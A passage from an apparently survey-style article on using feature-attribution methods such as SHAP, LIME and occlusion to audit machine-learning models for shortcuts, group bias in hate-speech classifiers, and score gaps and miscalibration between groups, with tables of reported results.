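They fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, and computed SHAP scores for each token in the training notes. Words such as "discharge" and "dc" were consistently among the strongest contributors to a prediction of discharge. The team replaced the flagged words in the training notes with a mask symbol, left the test notes unchanged, and retrained the model with the same settings.

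| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A model that predicted the base rate of 22% for every patient would score about 0.17. The score improves with both calibration and discrimination (the ability to rank patients correctly). Discrimination got slightly worse, so the improvement presumably comes from calibration. Cho and colleagues also report better calibration curves. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the retrained model found 57, while the original found 68, and false alarms fell from about 43 to about 29.

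It's less clear what SHAP contributed. The team flagged a word only if it had a high SHAP score and was on a list of discharge-related terms they had drawn up beforehand. SHAP could therefore narrow the list, but could not add a word that nobody had thought of. If the model also relied on a surgeon's name or the template of a form, this audit would have missed it. Masking the whole list without computing any scores might have worked just as well, but Cho and colleagues did not report trying it. They also acknowledge that they did not mask random words for comparison.

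The retrained model could also have learned to treat the mask symbol as a sign of discharge, because the symbol replaced the discharge words in the training notes. No test note contains the symbol, so that alone could make the predictions more cautious. Some of the masked words may also have been legitimate evidence. If a surgeon writes "home tomorrow" before the model makes its prediction, a hospital might reasonably want the model to use it. SHAP did establish that the suspected words were influential even after the timestamp filter, which a list of those words alone could not have shown.

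### What the successful audits had in common

In most of these cases the cue was something a person could point to, such as a tag, a letter or a word. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME could not explain a model that classifies sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour covers the whole image and no single patch accounts for the label. The fine detail that the factory detector relied on was also spread across the image, and Kauffmann and colleagues found the problem only after changing what the scores referred to. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19* used a different method, training models to detect sharpness and contrast directly, and found that both were shortcuts in a public dataset of COVID-19 X-rays.

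The audits also drew on many examples. A single high score on a blue border would look like noise. Even people who had studied heatmaps for every class missed the aeroplane shortcut until SpRAy grouped the heatmaps.

Someone then had to recognise that a cue was improper. Crowd workers could do this for posts about religion, and almost anyone can do it for questions about photographs. Judging whether the diaphragm is a proper cue in an X-ray takes some medical knowledge (DeGrave and Janizek were both training as doctors). Even experts might disagree about whether "home tomorrow" is a proper cue.

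The more convincing audits changed the cue and measured the effect, and such a test can also hide a whole region of the image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained chest X-ray models on full images and then tested them with parts blacked out. For all five conditions they studied, the models did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. Some of this is legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs. The result for pneumonia is harder to justify because it affects the lungs, yet models trained and tested with a rectangle covering the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for it. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60.

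## Finding the words that carry social bias in text classifiers

Real classifiers have had the same fault as the toy model for years. As *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) recounts, Dixon and colleagues and later Borkan and colleagues showed that classifiers have a higher false-positive rate on text containing words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jewish". Much of this bias comes from the training data. Hate speech is rare, so researchers collect it by searching for keywords or by sampling forums where it is common. In such data, the name of a group can predict hate well, so a classifier can score well by treating the name itself as evidence.

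Large language models that do the same job still show gaps between groups, but the cause can be harder to see. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the language model GLM flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 false positives for Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the benchmark includes such items only for some groups. When only the group named in a sentence changed, the gaps in false positives shrank towards zero, but the gaps in missed hate speech remained. Attribution scores might show which words caused a gap, which raw error rates don't.

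### Group names as a training penalty

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) made early use of attribution scores to find and reduce this bias. They fine-tuned BERT, a widely used 2018 language model, on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Annotators had labelled 2,027 of the posts as hateful. The classifier flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans as hateful, apparently because it contained the word "black".

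Their scores came from a method called sampling and occlusion (SOC), which is occlusion averaged over many different sets of neighbouring words:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the model's raw output for "hate" minus its raw output for "non-hate", and $x \setminus p$ is the text with the phrase $p$ masked. A language model repeatedly resamples the words around $p$, written $x_\delta$, and the score is the average over these versions. This is meant to separate a word's own effect from its interactions with other words. In the toy model, ordinary occlusion gives "gay" a score of 2.5 in "gay man", because deleting it also removes its interaction with "man". If the resampling keeps "man" in one version out of ten, SOC gives 1.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.6, which is close to the 1.5 that "gay" adds alone.

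Kennedy and colleagues averaged the scores for each word over the test posts. The top 20 words for BERT included several slurs, as they should, but also "mosques", "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". They also included "nitrous" and "niro", presumably because BERT splits these words into pieces, some of which also occur in a slur. Without the scores, no one would have thought to check "nitrous".

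To measure the damage, the team collected 12,500 New York Times articles that mentioned one of 25 group names and assumed that none was hateful, quotations aside. BERT flagged 22% of them. They then retrained the model with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

$L'$ is the usual classification loss, $S$ is the list of group names, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the scores. Because SOC mostly leaves out interactions with other words, penalizing it reduces the effect of the word alone but still lets the word affect the prediction in a hateful context. The simpler alternative was to delete the 25 names from every post.

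The table gives the results for Gab. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column comes from *Reproducibility Report* (2021), in which Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick reran the experiment largely with the original code.

| Model | Recall | F1 | News articles correctly passed | The same, in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.8% | 67.9% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| Group names deleted | 60.1% | 63.4% | 89.8% | 84.4% |
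| Penalty on occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.7% | 64.1% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 1.0 | 69.4% | 66.7% | 90.1% | not run |

Deleting the names helped about as much on the news articles as the strongest penalty did. Recall was higher with the penalty than with deletion, 69% against 60%, which makes sense because a classifier will miss some attacks if the target's name has been deleted. F1 rose from 67.9% to 69.5%, less than the spread between training runs. After retraining, "muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the ranking of words and "jews" dropped 773, while "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. "Stayed" and "ought" also rose, which suggests that the penalty had shifted some of the model's reliance to other accidental patterns in the data.

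Purohit and colleagues confirmed the basic effect on Gab but found it much smaller for SOC than for plain occlusion. On posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, they found no gain from the SOC penalty, with 91.9% of articles passed before and 90.9% after, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3% to 95.4%.

For this bias, a model much simpler than BERT was enough to suggest which words to check. Kennedy and colleagues picked the 25 names from the largest weights of a linear bag-of-words model, which treats a text as an unordered set of words, and then used SOC to check that BERT had the same bias.

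### Necessary words and sufficient words

A hate speech classifier should take the target of a post into account. "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not, so the word "women" should matter a great deal in the first sentence, but it should not trigger the prediction on its own. One attribution score can't express both requirements, so *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses two, one for how necessary a word is to the prediction and one for how sufficient it is.

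The necessity of a word is the probability that the prediction flips when something else takes the word's place. Its sufficiency is the probability that putting the word into a similar text, one that the model did not flag, makes the model flag it. For a word $a$ at position $i$, with the model predicting $y$ ("hateful") and $y'$ as the opposite:

$$N = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

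$$S = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

Here $c$ is a text in the neighbourhood of the original, $a'$ is a replacement for $a$, and the arrow means "set to". (One deletion test for faithfulness is also called sufficiency, but it is a different quantity, for which low values are good.) If the toy model flags comments at 50% or more, "gay" and "man" are both fully necessary in "gay man", since replacing either one drops the probability below that threshold. Neither is sufficient, since "gay" alone reaches only 38%.

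For real sentences, Balkır and colleagues estimate the two numbers by rewriting:

1. Mask a random set of words. For necessity, the set includes the word under study. For sufficiency, it leaves that word in place and masks others.
2. Fill the gaps with a language model trained on harmless comments, which can put between one and seven tokens into each gap.
3. Run the rewritten sentences through the classifier. Necessity is roughly the share in which the "hateful" prediction disappears, and sufficiency is roughly the share in which it survives.
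4. Weight the results so that each word gets its fair share. A rewrite that replaces $k$ words of a sentence of length $n$ has weight $1/k$ for necessity and $1/(n-k)$ for sufficiency.

They aimed for about 100 rewrites per word. The training on harmless comments matters because a general language model might complete a sentence about Muslims with something hateful, which the classifier would be right to flag. The method needs only the classifier's yes-or-no outputs.

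In one of their examples, a classifier trained on tweets was tested on the sentence "These women disgust me so much". The necessity of "women" was 0.99 and that of "disgust" was 0.96, so the prediction needed both words. When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20 and the sufficiency of "Muslims" was 1, which means the classifier flagged the sentence almost regardless of what it said about Muslims.

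Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers, two on each of three datasets, one for the label "hate" and one for the broader label "abuse". They computed the scores on openly hateful sentences about women and about Muslims from HateCheck, a set of hand-written tests for hate speech classifiers. Then they measured how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups, such as "I live with two Muslims", using about 45 sentences per group. The datasets are named after their first authors.

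| Training data | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

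Across the twelve pairs of classifier and group, the correlation with the share flagged is about 0.95 for sufficiency, 0.76 for the SHAP scores that Balkır and colleagues computed on the same sentences, and 0.62 for LIME. Twelve pairs is a small sample, but individual cases support the comparison. The "abuse" classifiers trained on Founta and Davidson had nearly the same SHAP score for "Muslims" (0.39 and 0.37), yet the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%.

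Classifiers with low necessity tend to make a different error, flagging abusive language regardless of its target. The Founta "abuse" classifier had the lowest average necessity across the two groups (0.54 for "women", 0.65 for "Muslims") and flagged 37% of rants about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen "hate" classifier had the highest (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged none. This pattern is less consistent than the one for sufficiency. The Vidgen "abuse" classifier had a necessity of 0.82 for both groups but still flagged 61% of insults to individuals, although a classifier trained to detect abuse arguably should flag them.

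Kennedy and colleagues tested penalties based on two attribution methods, both forms of occlusion, and Balkır and colleagues compared four scores on a set of templates. Neither study shows which method an auditor should use on ordinary comments.

### Sixteen methods against one measure of unfairness

Wang and colleagues set out to answer that question, in the largest study of it so far. They used two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and three kinds of bias: race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They fine-tuned BERT and its relative RoBERTa to detect toxic comments. They also prompted three small instruction-tuned language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer yes or no to the question of whether a comment was toxic. (Bias in longer generated text needs other methods.)

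For each combination of group and predicted class, they calculated the fairness correlation, which is the correlation between sensitive token reliance and individual unfairness. They then averaged the absolute values. A method does well if it shows heavy reliance on the group word in the comments where swapping the group shifts the prediction.

The table gives the results for race on Civil Comments, ordered by performance on BERT. "L2" and "mean" show how the team combined a token's embedding scores. DeepLift passes scores backwards through the network, as LRP does, but relative to a baseline. Attention flow is another way of tracing attention through the layers. DecompX and ProgInfer are newer methods, each with results for only one of the two models. Comprehensiveness, the deletion test for faithfulness, is in percentage points, and higher is better.

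| Method | Fairness correlation, BERT | Fairness correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Comprehensiveness, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, unsigned | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 22.5 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 | 20.1 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
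| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 4.7 | 12.4 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | – | 16.1 | – |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
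| ProgInfer | – | 0.025 | – | 10.3 |

A correlation of 0.66 means that reliance accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness, which is useful for deciding which comments to look at first. The best correlation on Qwen3-4B, 0.32, corresponds to about 10%. A method that works on one model may be worthless on another. Attention rollout's correlation drops from 0.59 on BERT to 0.02 on Qwen3-4B. Kernel SHAP, the method with the most theory behind it, is weak on BERT and useless on Qwen3-4B. Sampling noise may be part of the reason, since Kernel SHAP estimates its scores from a limited number of altered texts. Only occlusion and the L2 methods do reasonably well on both models, and some of occlusion's success may come from its overlap with the unfairness measure, since occlusion deletes the same word that the measure swaps.

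Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern for gender and religion, on Jigsaw, in a small test of tweet sentiment, and on two other language models. Correlations were low mainly in models with little unfairness to detect. The word list used to compute reliance didn't need to be complete, since the correlations hardly changed when they used only a handful of pronouns such as "he" and "her" but measured unfairness with the full list of 222 words per gender. They reasonably excluded comments that referred to a group with slurs, because a slur can be proper evidence of toxicity. But an audit with the same exclusion would have missed most of GLM's false positives on comments about Black people.

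### Why the sign hurts and faithfulness doesn't help

Each "mean" version does worse than the L2 version of the same method. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a signed score has to be right about whether a word pushed the output up or down, while an L2 norm ignores direction. Individual unfairness is an absolute value, so the direction adds nothing. If "black" raises the probability of "toxic" by 20 points in one comment and lowers it by 20 in another, and swapping in "white" undoes each effect, both comments have the same unfairness but opposite signed scores.

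The occlusion results suggest that the sign is the smaller part of the problem, since signed occlusion is nearly as good as unsigned on BERT and slightly better on Qwen3-4B. Occlusion measures the direction of a word's effect by removing the word. The mean of a gradient averages over hundreds of embedding dimensions whose effects largely cancel, and what remains is probably mostly noise.

The table shows no relation between how faithful a method is and how well it finds bias. On BERT, DecompX has the highest comprehensiveness but only a middling fairness correlation, while unsigned occlusion has the highest fairness correlation and nearly the lowest comprehensiveness. An auditor who chose a method by its comprehensiveness would therefore have missed the best one for BERT. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The faithfulness tests use the scores of all the words in a text, while an audit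 for bias uses only those of the group words. The tests also mask words, while unfairness is measured by swapping them. A third reason probably applies to unsigned scores, which rank words that count against the prediction alongside words that support it. Masking the top few removes both kinds, so the probability hardly changes.

### From single comments to whole models

Choosing the fairest of several models is a separate task from finding suspicious comments. Wang and colleagues tested it with seven versions of each fine-tuned model (the original and six trained with standard methods for reducing bias) and four prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by their average absolute reliance over a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared the ranking with the individual unfairness measured on the test set. As a baseline, they ranked the versions by unfairness measured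 on the validation comments.

No attribution method consistently matched the baseline, which ranked the language-model prompts perfectly. The attribution methods did worse than a random ordering at picking the single fairest version, and they often required more computation than the baseline. Wang and colleagues advise against using them for this purpose.

They say this happens because training or prompting a model to be less biased also changes how attribution methods score it. Part of that change may be in scale. If one model's gradients are twice as large as another's throughout, the difference doesn't change how comments rank within each model, but it makes the first model look twice as reliant on group words.

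The team also tested whether the difference in average reliance between groups predicted the gaps in their accuracy, false positives and false negatives. It did no better than chance, but neither did measuring the gaps directly on the validation set, so the gaps may have been too unstable to predict.

### Penalising reliance, then looking for bias again

Like Kennedy and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained models with a penalty on the scores of group words. They chose the strength of the penalty by a combination of accuracy and fairness, whereas some earlier work had used accuracy alone. Most of the attribution methods they tried reduced bias on several measures with little loss of accuracy, and the gap in false negatives between groups shrank most consistently. For example, when they used integrated gradients to reduce racial bias in BERT, that gap fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points and accuracy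 fell from 79.0% to 78.0%, but the gap in accuracy between the groups rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points.

Combining the penalty with augmented training data, in which each comment also appears with the group swapped, reduced average unfairness for race to 0.001 points. Such a low figure isn't necessarily good, because a model that ignores group words altogether has no unfairness of this kind but can't distinguish "I hate women" from "I hate oranges".

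If developers have trained a model so that group words get low attribution scores, low scores no longer show a later auditor that the model is fair. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on the BERT models they had trained with a penalty. Occlusion and the L2 methods other than integrated gradients still worked, and their fairness correlations changed little or rose. Attention did much worse, especially on models whose penalty had used attention, and integrated gradients did worse on models whose penalty had used gradients. An auditor would do well to ask which attribution method the penalty used and choose a different one.

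Dimanov and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2020, that a model can stay biased while its explanations show no sign of it. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study measuring only how large the scores were. Scores can shrink on every comment and still be highest on the comments where the model is least fair. An auditor who compares comments within one model may therefore still find the bias, but one who looks at a single heatmap may miss it because the group word isn't highlighted.

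### Asking the model, and asking people

Asking the language model about its own answers would be an easier way to look for bias. Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 for racial bias in two ways. First, they asked the model whether stereotypes or biases had influenced its previous answer. Second, they asked it to list the five or ten words that had most influenced the answer, and counted the answer as biased if a group word was among them. For comparison, they flagged the half of the comments with the highest L2 gradient score on the group word. If a test works, the comments it flags should have a higher average unfairness than the rest.

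| Test | Comments flagged | Mean unfairness, flagged | Mean unfairness, not flagged | Fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked whether it was biased | 86 of 4,000 | 0.065 | 2.59 | – |
| Model lists five words | 2,063 of 3,967 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 0.104 |
| Model lists ten words | 2,176 of 3,650 | 2.93 | 1.56 | 0.070 |
| Top half by gradient score | 2,000 of 4,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 0.194 |

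Asking the model directly whether its answers were biased was misleading, because the few it labeled biased were among its fairest. The gradient score did far better, since the half of the comments it flagged contained about 98% of all the unfairness.

The last column is less impressive, probably because it compares comments only within the same group and predicted class. If so, some of the contrast between 5.02 and 0.09 must come from differences between those categories. The model's confidence could also explain part of the contrast. When a model is almost certain of an answer, its output is nearly flat, so the gradient is small for every word and a swap changes little. Ranking the comments by the model's uncertainty, without any attribution, might reproduce much of the result. The baselines were also weak, since they were small models judging themselves. A frontier model of late 2026 might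 be much better at judging another model's answers.

Wang and colleagues also ran a study with six people. They took 48 comments related to race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. An annotator read each comment, judged whether it was toxic, and then saw either three signed or three unsigned explanations. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to interpret and how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. The team then correlated the bias ratings with individual unfairness.

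| Explanation | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, unsigned | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input times gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

People found input times gradient with the L2 norm the easiest to interpret but learned almost nothing about bias from it, while attention was the hardest to interpret and came second in helping them judge bias. Four of the six people said that unsigned explanations helped them more. Signed and unsigned occlusion scores differ only in direction, not size, so the gap between their correlations of 0.43 and 0.34 would be interesting if it were reliable. But with 48 comments, the true value behind a correlation of 0.43 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.64. The study also never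 had people rate the model's bias from the comment and the prediction alone, so it can't show how much the explanations added.

The description of the 48 comments is also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that the models had classified all of them correctly, but they report separate correlations for "correct predictions only" (0.60 for unsigned occlusion and 0.57 for attention). These differ from the correlations for all 48 comments, although the two sets would be identical if every prediction had been correct. The separate figures may cover only the cases in which the annotator's own opinion on toxicity was right, but they don't explain this. The figures for all 48 comments are safer to rely on.

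## Tracing score gaps and miscalibration between groups

An auditor checking a comment filter for bias against a group can start with the word that names the group, but many models that score people have no such word in their input. A hospital model that never receives a patient's ethnicity might still give one ethnic group higher risk scores, because postcodes and medical histories differ between groups. The auditor then starts from the gap in average scores and looks for the features that produce it.

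### Splitting a gap between features

Shapley values suit this task because they add up. A person's score is the baseline plus the attribution scores of all the features:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(x)$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the model's average output over some reference set. The auditor averages both sides over everyone in group A, does the same for group B, and subtracts. If both groups have the same baseline, $\phi_0$ cancels:

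$$E[f(x) \mid A] - E[f(x) \mid B] = \sum_i \big(E[\phi_i(x) \mid A] - E[\phi_i(x) \mid B]\big)$$

The gap in mean score between two groups equals the sum, across features, of the gaps in mean attribution. Suppose a hospital model predicts a patient's probability of readmission from only postcode and the number of prior visits.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
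| Postcode | +0.05 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| Prior visits | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mean score | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Postcode accounts for three quarters of the gap. If the auditor had measured each group against its own average, the attributions would sum to zero on average in both groups and would not show the gap. The three-quarters figure assumes that the attribution scores are equally accurate for both groups, which they may not be.

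Lundberg described this use of SHAP in 2020. The SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tries it on 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default doesn't depend on sex. When the simulation under-reported women's income, women got higher risk scores, and SHAP correctly attributed the gap to reported income. In a harder scenario, under-reported job histories raised women's scores, while under-recorded defaults lowered them through a shopping score that correlated with sex. The two errors offset each other, so the mean scores showed no gap, but the breakdown by feature showed two large gaps with opposite signs.

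SHAP's tutorial then adds sex as an input. The part of the gap attributed to the shopping score, which comes from faulty labels, moves to sex. The part attributed to job history, which comes from a faulty feature, stays where it is. But if women's reported income is lower, attribution can't show whether the cause is a reporting error or a real difference in income.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, reach the same split with a different method. They multiply each person's score by +1 in one group and −1 in the other, divide it by the group's share of the population, and compute Shapley values for the result. They also extend the method to gaps between groups among people with the same true outcome, which requires outcome labels.

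Their most useful experiment used a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The team retrained it to suppress the influence of sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the attributions to marital status and family relationship rose, and the gap between men and women shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184. The two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people. An auditor who checked only the attribution to sex would have thought the gap was gone, when adding up the attributions to all the features would have shown that nearly all of it remained. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that the protected feature's own Shapley values are enough to test for equal treatment in a linear model with independent features, and gives a counterexample for features that depend on each other.

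The sum is fixed, but how it divides between features depends on the method. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, extend the split to error rates and add a statistical test of whether a feature contributes differently in each group. On the same census data, they find that age and working hours penalise women, while marital status penalises men. Begley and colleagues had found marital status to be a main source of the gap between the sexes. The studies define a feature's contribution differently, so both may be right, but a company deciding whether to drop marital status would get conflicting advice.

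### The same attributions with and without an error

A gap in scores isn't necessarily an error. Suppose the readmission model above gives identical scores to patients at two hospitals, but outcomes differ between the hospitals.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, group A | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Mean score, group B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gap from postcode | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gap from prior visits | 0.03 | 0.03 |
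| Patients readmitted, group A | 30% | 42% |
| Patients readmitted, group B | 30% | 30% |
| Average error for group A | 12 points too high | none |

The model is miscalibrated for group A at the first hospital but not at the second. The attributions are identical because the calculation uses only the model and its inputs, so an auditor needs labels to tell the two hospitals apart. Once the auditor has found the error at the first hospital, postcode is the natural feature to suspect, and the auditor can retrain the model without it. Retraining without postcode at the second hospital might well create an error by pushing group A's scores below its true rate.

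A model can appear miscalibrated between groups even when neither its scores nor its attributions show a gap, as in one of SHAP's simulated scenarios. The labels record a default for 30% of women and 40% of men, but no input correlates with sex, so the model should predict an average risk of about 35% for both groups. Judged by the labels, its predictions are about five points too high for women and five points too low for men, and an auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that the model is biased against women. That conclusion would be wrong because 40% of women actually default, so the predictions are about five points too low for both sexes.

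Even with good labels, miscalibration is easy to miss. The usual tool is a reliability diagram, which sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed rate. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) shows one model that looks well calibrated when every bin holds the same number of cases, but badly calibrated for predictions between 0.5 and 0.9 when every bin has the same width. Opposite errors within a bin can also cancel out. These problems are worse for small groups, which have few people in each bin. Attribution can't help with these problems. In the discharge audit, too, recorded outcomes were needed to show that masking the flagged words had improved calibration.

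### From a miscalibrated group to a missing feature

In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) combine labels and attribution to pursue predictive parity, which means that a given score implies the same chance of the outcome in every group. They tested many methods on ten tabular datasets. Those that used no group data couldn't consistently beat tuning the model for accuracy, probably because general recalibration mostly helps the largest group. An auditor will therefore probably need to know each person's group as well as their outcome.

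For groups $i$ and $j$, the quantity they want to explain is the gap in outcomes $Y$ among people with the same score $s$:

$$\text{QPD}(s) = E[Y \mid S = s, G = i] - E[Y \mid S = s, G = j]$$

An attribution method needs a function to explain, and nobody has the function that turns a person's features into outcomes. Hsu and colleagues use a better model as a stand-in:

1. Use labels to find the worst-calibrated groups (three of seven in their experiments), and pool them. Everyone else forms the second pool.
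2. Train a better model that also has the candidate features the original lacks.
3. Compute SHAP scores for the better model, average them within each pool, and subtract, feature by feature.
4. Add the candidate with the largest gap to the original model and retrain it.

For example, suppose that among patients who score about 0.40, 28% of the first pool and 40% of the second return to hospital. The better model's attributions split the −0.12 gap into −0.09 for home care, −0.02 for distance from the hospital and −0.01 for the rest. The hospital should then try adding home care to its model.

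Hsu and colleagues report that adding only the top feature often had a similar effect to adding all of them, which matters to a company that pays to collect and maintain each feature. The result is promising, but they describe it only briefly in an appendix, and they don't compare the chosen feature with one picked at random or by its contribution to accuracy. The method also depends on the better model. If that model's predictions are also wrong for the same groups, its attributions will explain the wrong outcomes.

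### Searching for groups that nobody listed

All of these methods need a list of groups, so they can miss problems in subgroups that aren't listed. A model may treat men and women alike, and young and old alike, but still fail older unmarried women. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) presents a way to search for subgroups in which one feature has an unusual average attribution. In an example the paper takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, teachers steer bright students towards finance in the majority and towards mathematics in a minority, so a model that selects finance students misses the bright students in the minority.

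For a feature $j$ and a subgroup $g$ of a dataset with $n$ people, they measure

$$\text{AVG-FID}(j, g) = \left|\,\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{x \in g} \phi_j(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \phi_j(x)\right|$$

With Shapley values, this is the size of one term in the additive split when a subgroup is compared with everyone. Finding $g$ is hard because the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of sensitive attributes. Chang, Fishman and Neel treat the search as a game. One player uses a regression on the sensitive attributes to propose the subgroup with the most extreme total attribution, and the other penalizes subgroups that are too large or too small. The players repeat this until neither can gain much, and the search covers subgroups containing 1% to 25% of the data.

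The search covered four datasets, on school grades, reoffending (the COMPAS data), bank marketing and census incomes, and used LIME, SHAP, gradients and regression coefficients. It found large disparities in all four datasets, and these mostly held up on data kept out of the search. In about half the cases, combining attributes gave a larger disparity than any single attribute did.

In the most striking result, LIME's average score for age was 225 times as large in one census subgroup as in the whole population. But these are signed averages, in which opposite effects cancel. The overall average for age is close to zero, so almost any subgroup with an unusual age profile will look extreme by comparison. On COMPAS, the top subgroup for age under LIME was mainly young and non-Asian. Young people's scores for age differ from the average partly because they are young, which doesn't show that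 the model treats them differently. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations can drive the measure.

Their test with a planted defect suggests the same weakness. They simulated 4,000 people and made one feature count 50 times as much for older Hispanic people, about 13% of the sample. The top subgroup included 64% of the affected people, but the altered feature had a disparity of only 1.78, compared with 27.13 for being Hispanic and 10.6 for age. Its positive and negative effects probably cancelled within the group, while the group's much higher outcomes raised the scores of the features that identify it. The altered feature still stood out from the control dataset, where the largest disparity was 0.13, but an auditor would have seen two misleading features first.

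The next table shows how seven of the subgroups found in real data compare with everyone in the same dataset, in percentage points.

| Dataset and method | Feature | Positive predictions | False-positive rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | age | −16 | −7 | +24 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | age | +37 | +40 | −12 |
| COMPAS, gradient | arrest without charge | −24 | −12 | +37 |
| Bank, LIME | number of employees | +11 | +7 | −15 |
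| Bank, SHAP | Euribor interest rate | +11 | +7 | −17 |
| Census, LIME | age | −15 | −7 | +19 |
| Census, SHAP | education | +17 | +5 | −9 |

Calibration was worse than average in three subgroups and better in four, so an unusual attribution is a poor guide to miscalibration. The comparison also lacks random subgroups of the same size, which would differ from the average too. Chang and colleagues also searched directly for the subgroups with the most unusual false-positive rates. The largest importance disparities in those subgroups were between about a seventh and just under half the size of those found by searching for importance disparities. An auditor who has labels and cares about error rates should therefore search directly for unusual error rates.

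The strongest evidence for the method comes from a COMPAS subgroup, mostly Native American and African-American men, for whom the number of prior offences had an unusually high SHAP score. The model was only about 1% less accurate for them, but training a separate model raised their accuracy by 7% and cut false positives by 7.5%. If the team measured this on the held-out fifth of the data, the subgroup had about 110 people, and the gain in accuracy amounts to about eight more correct predictions.

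### Similar heatmaps, different error rates

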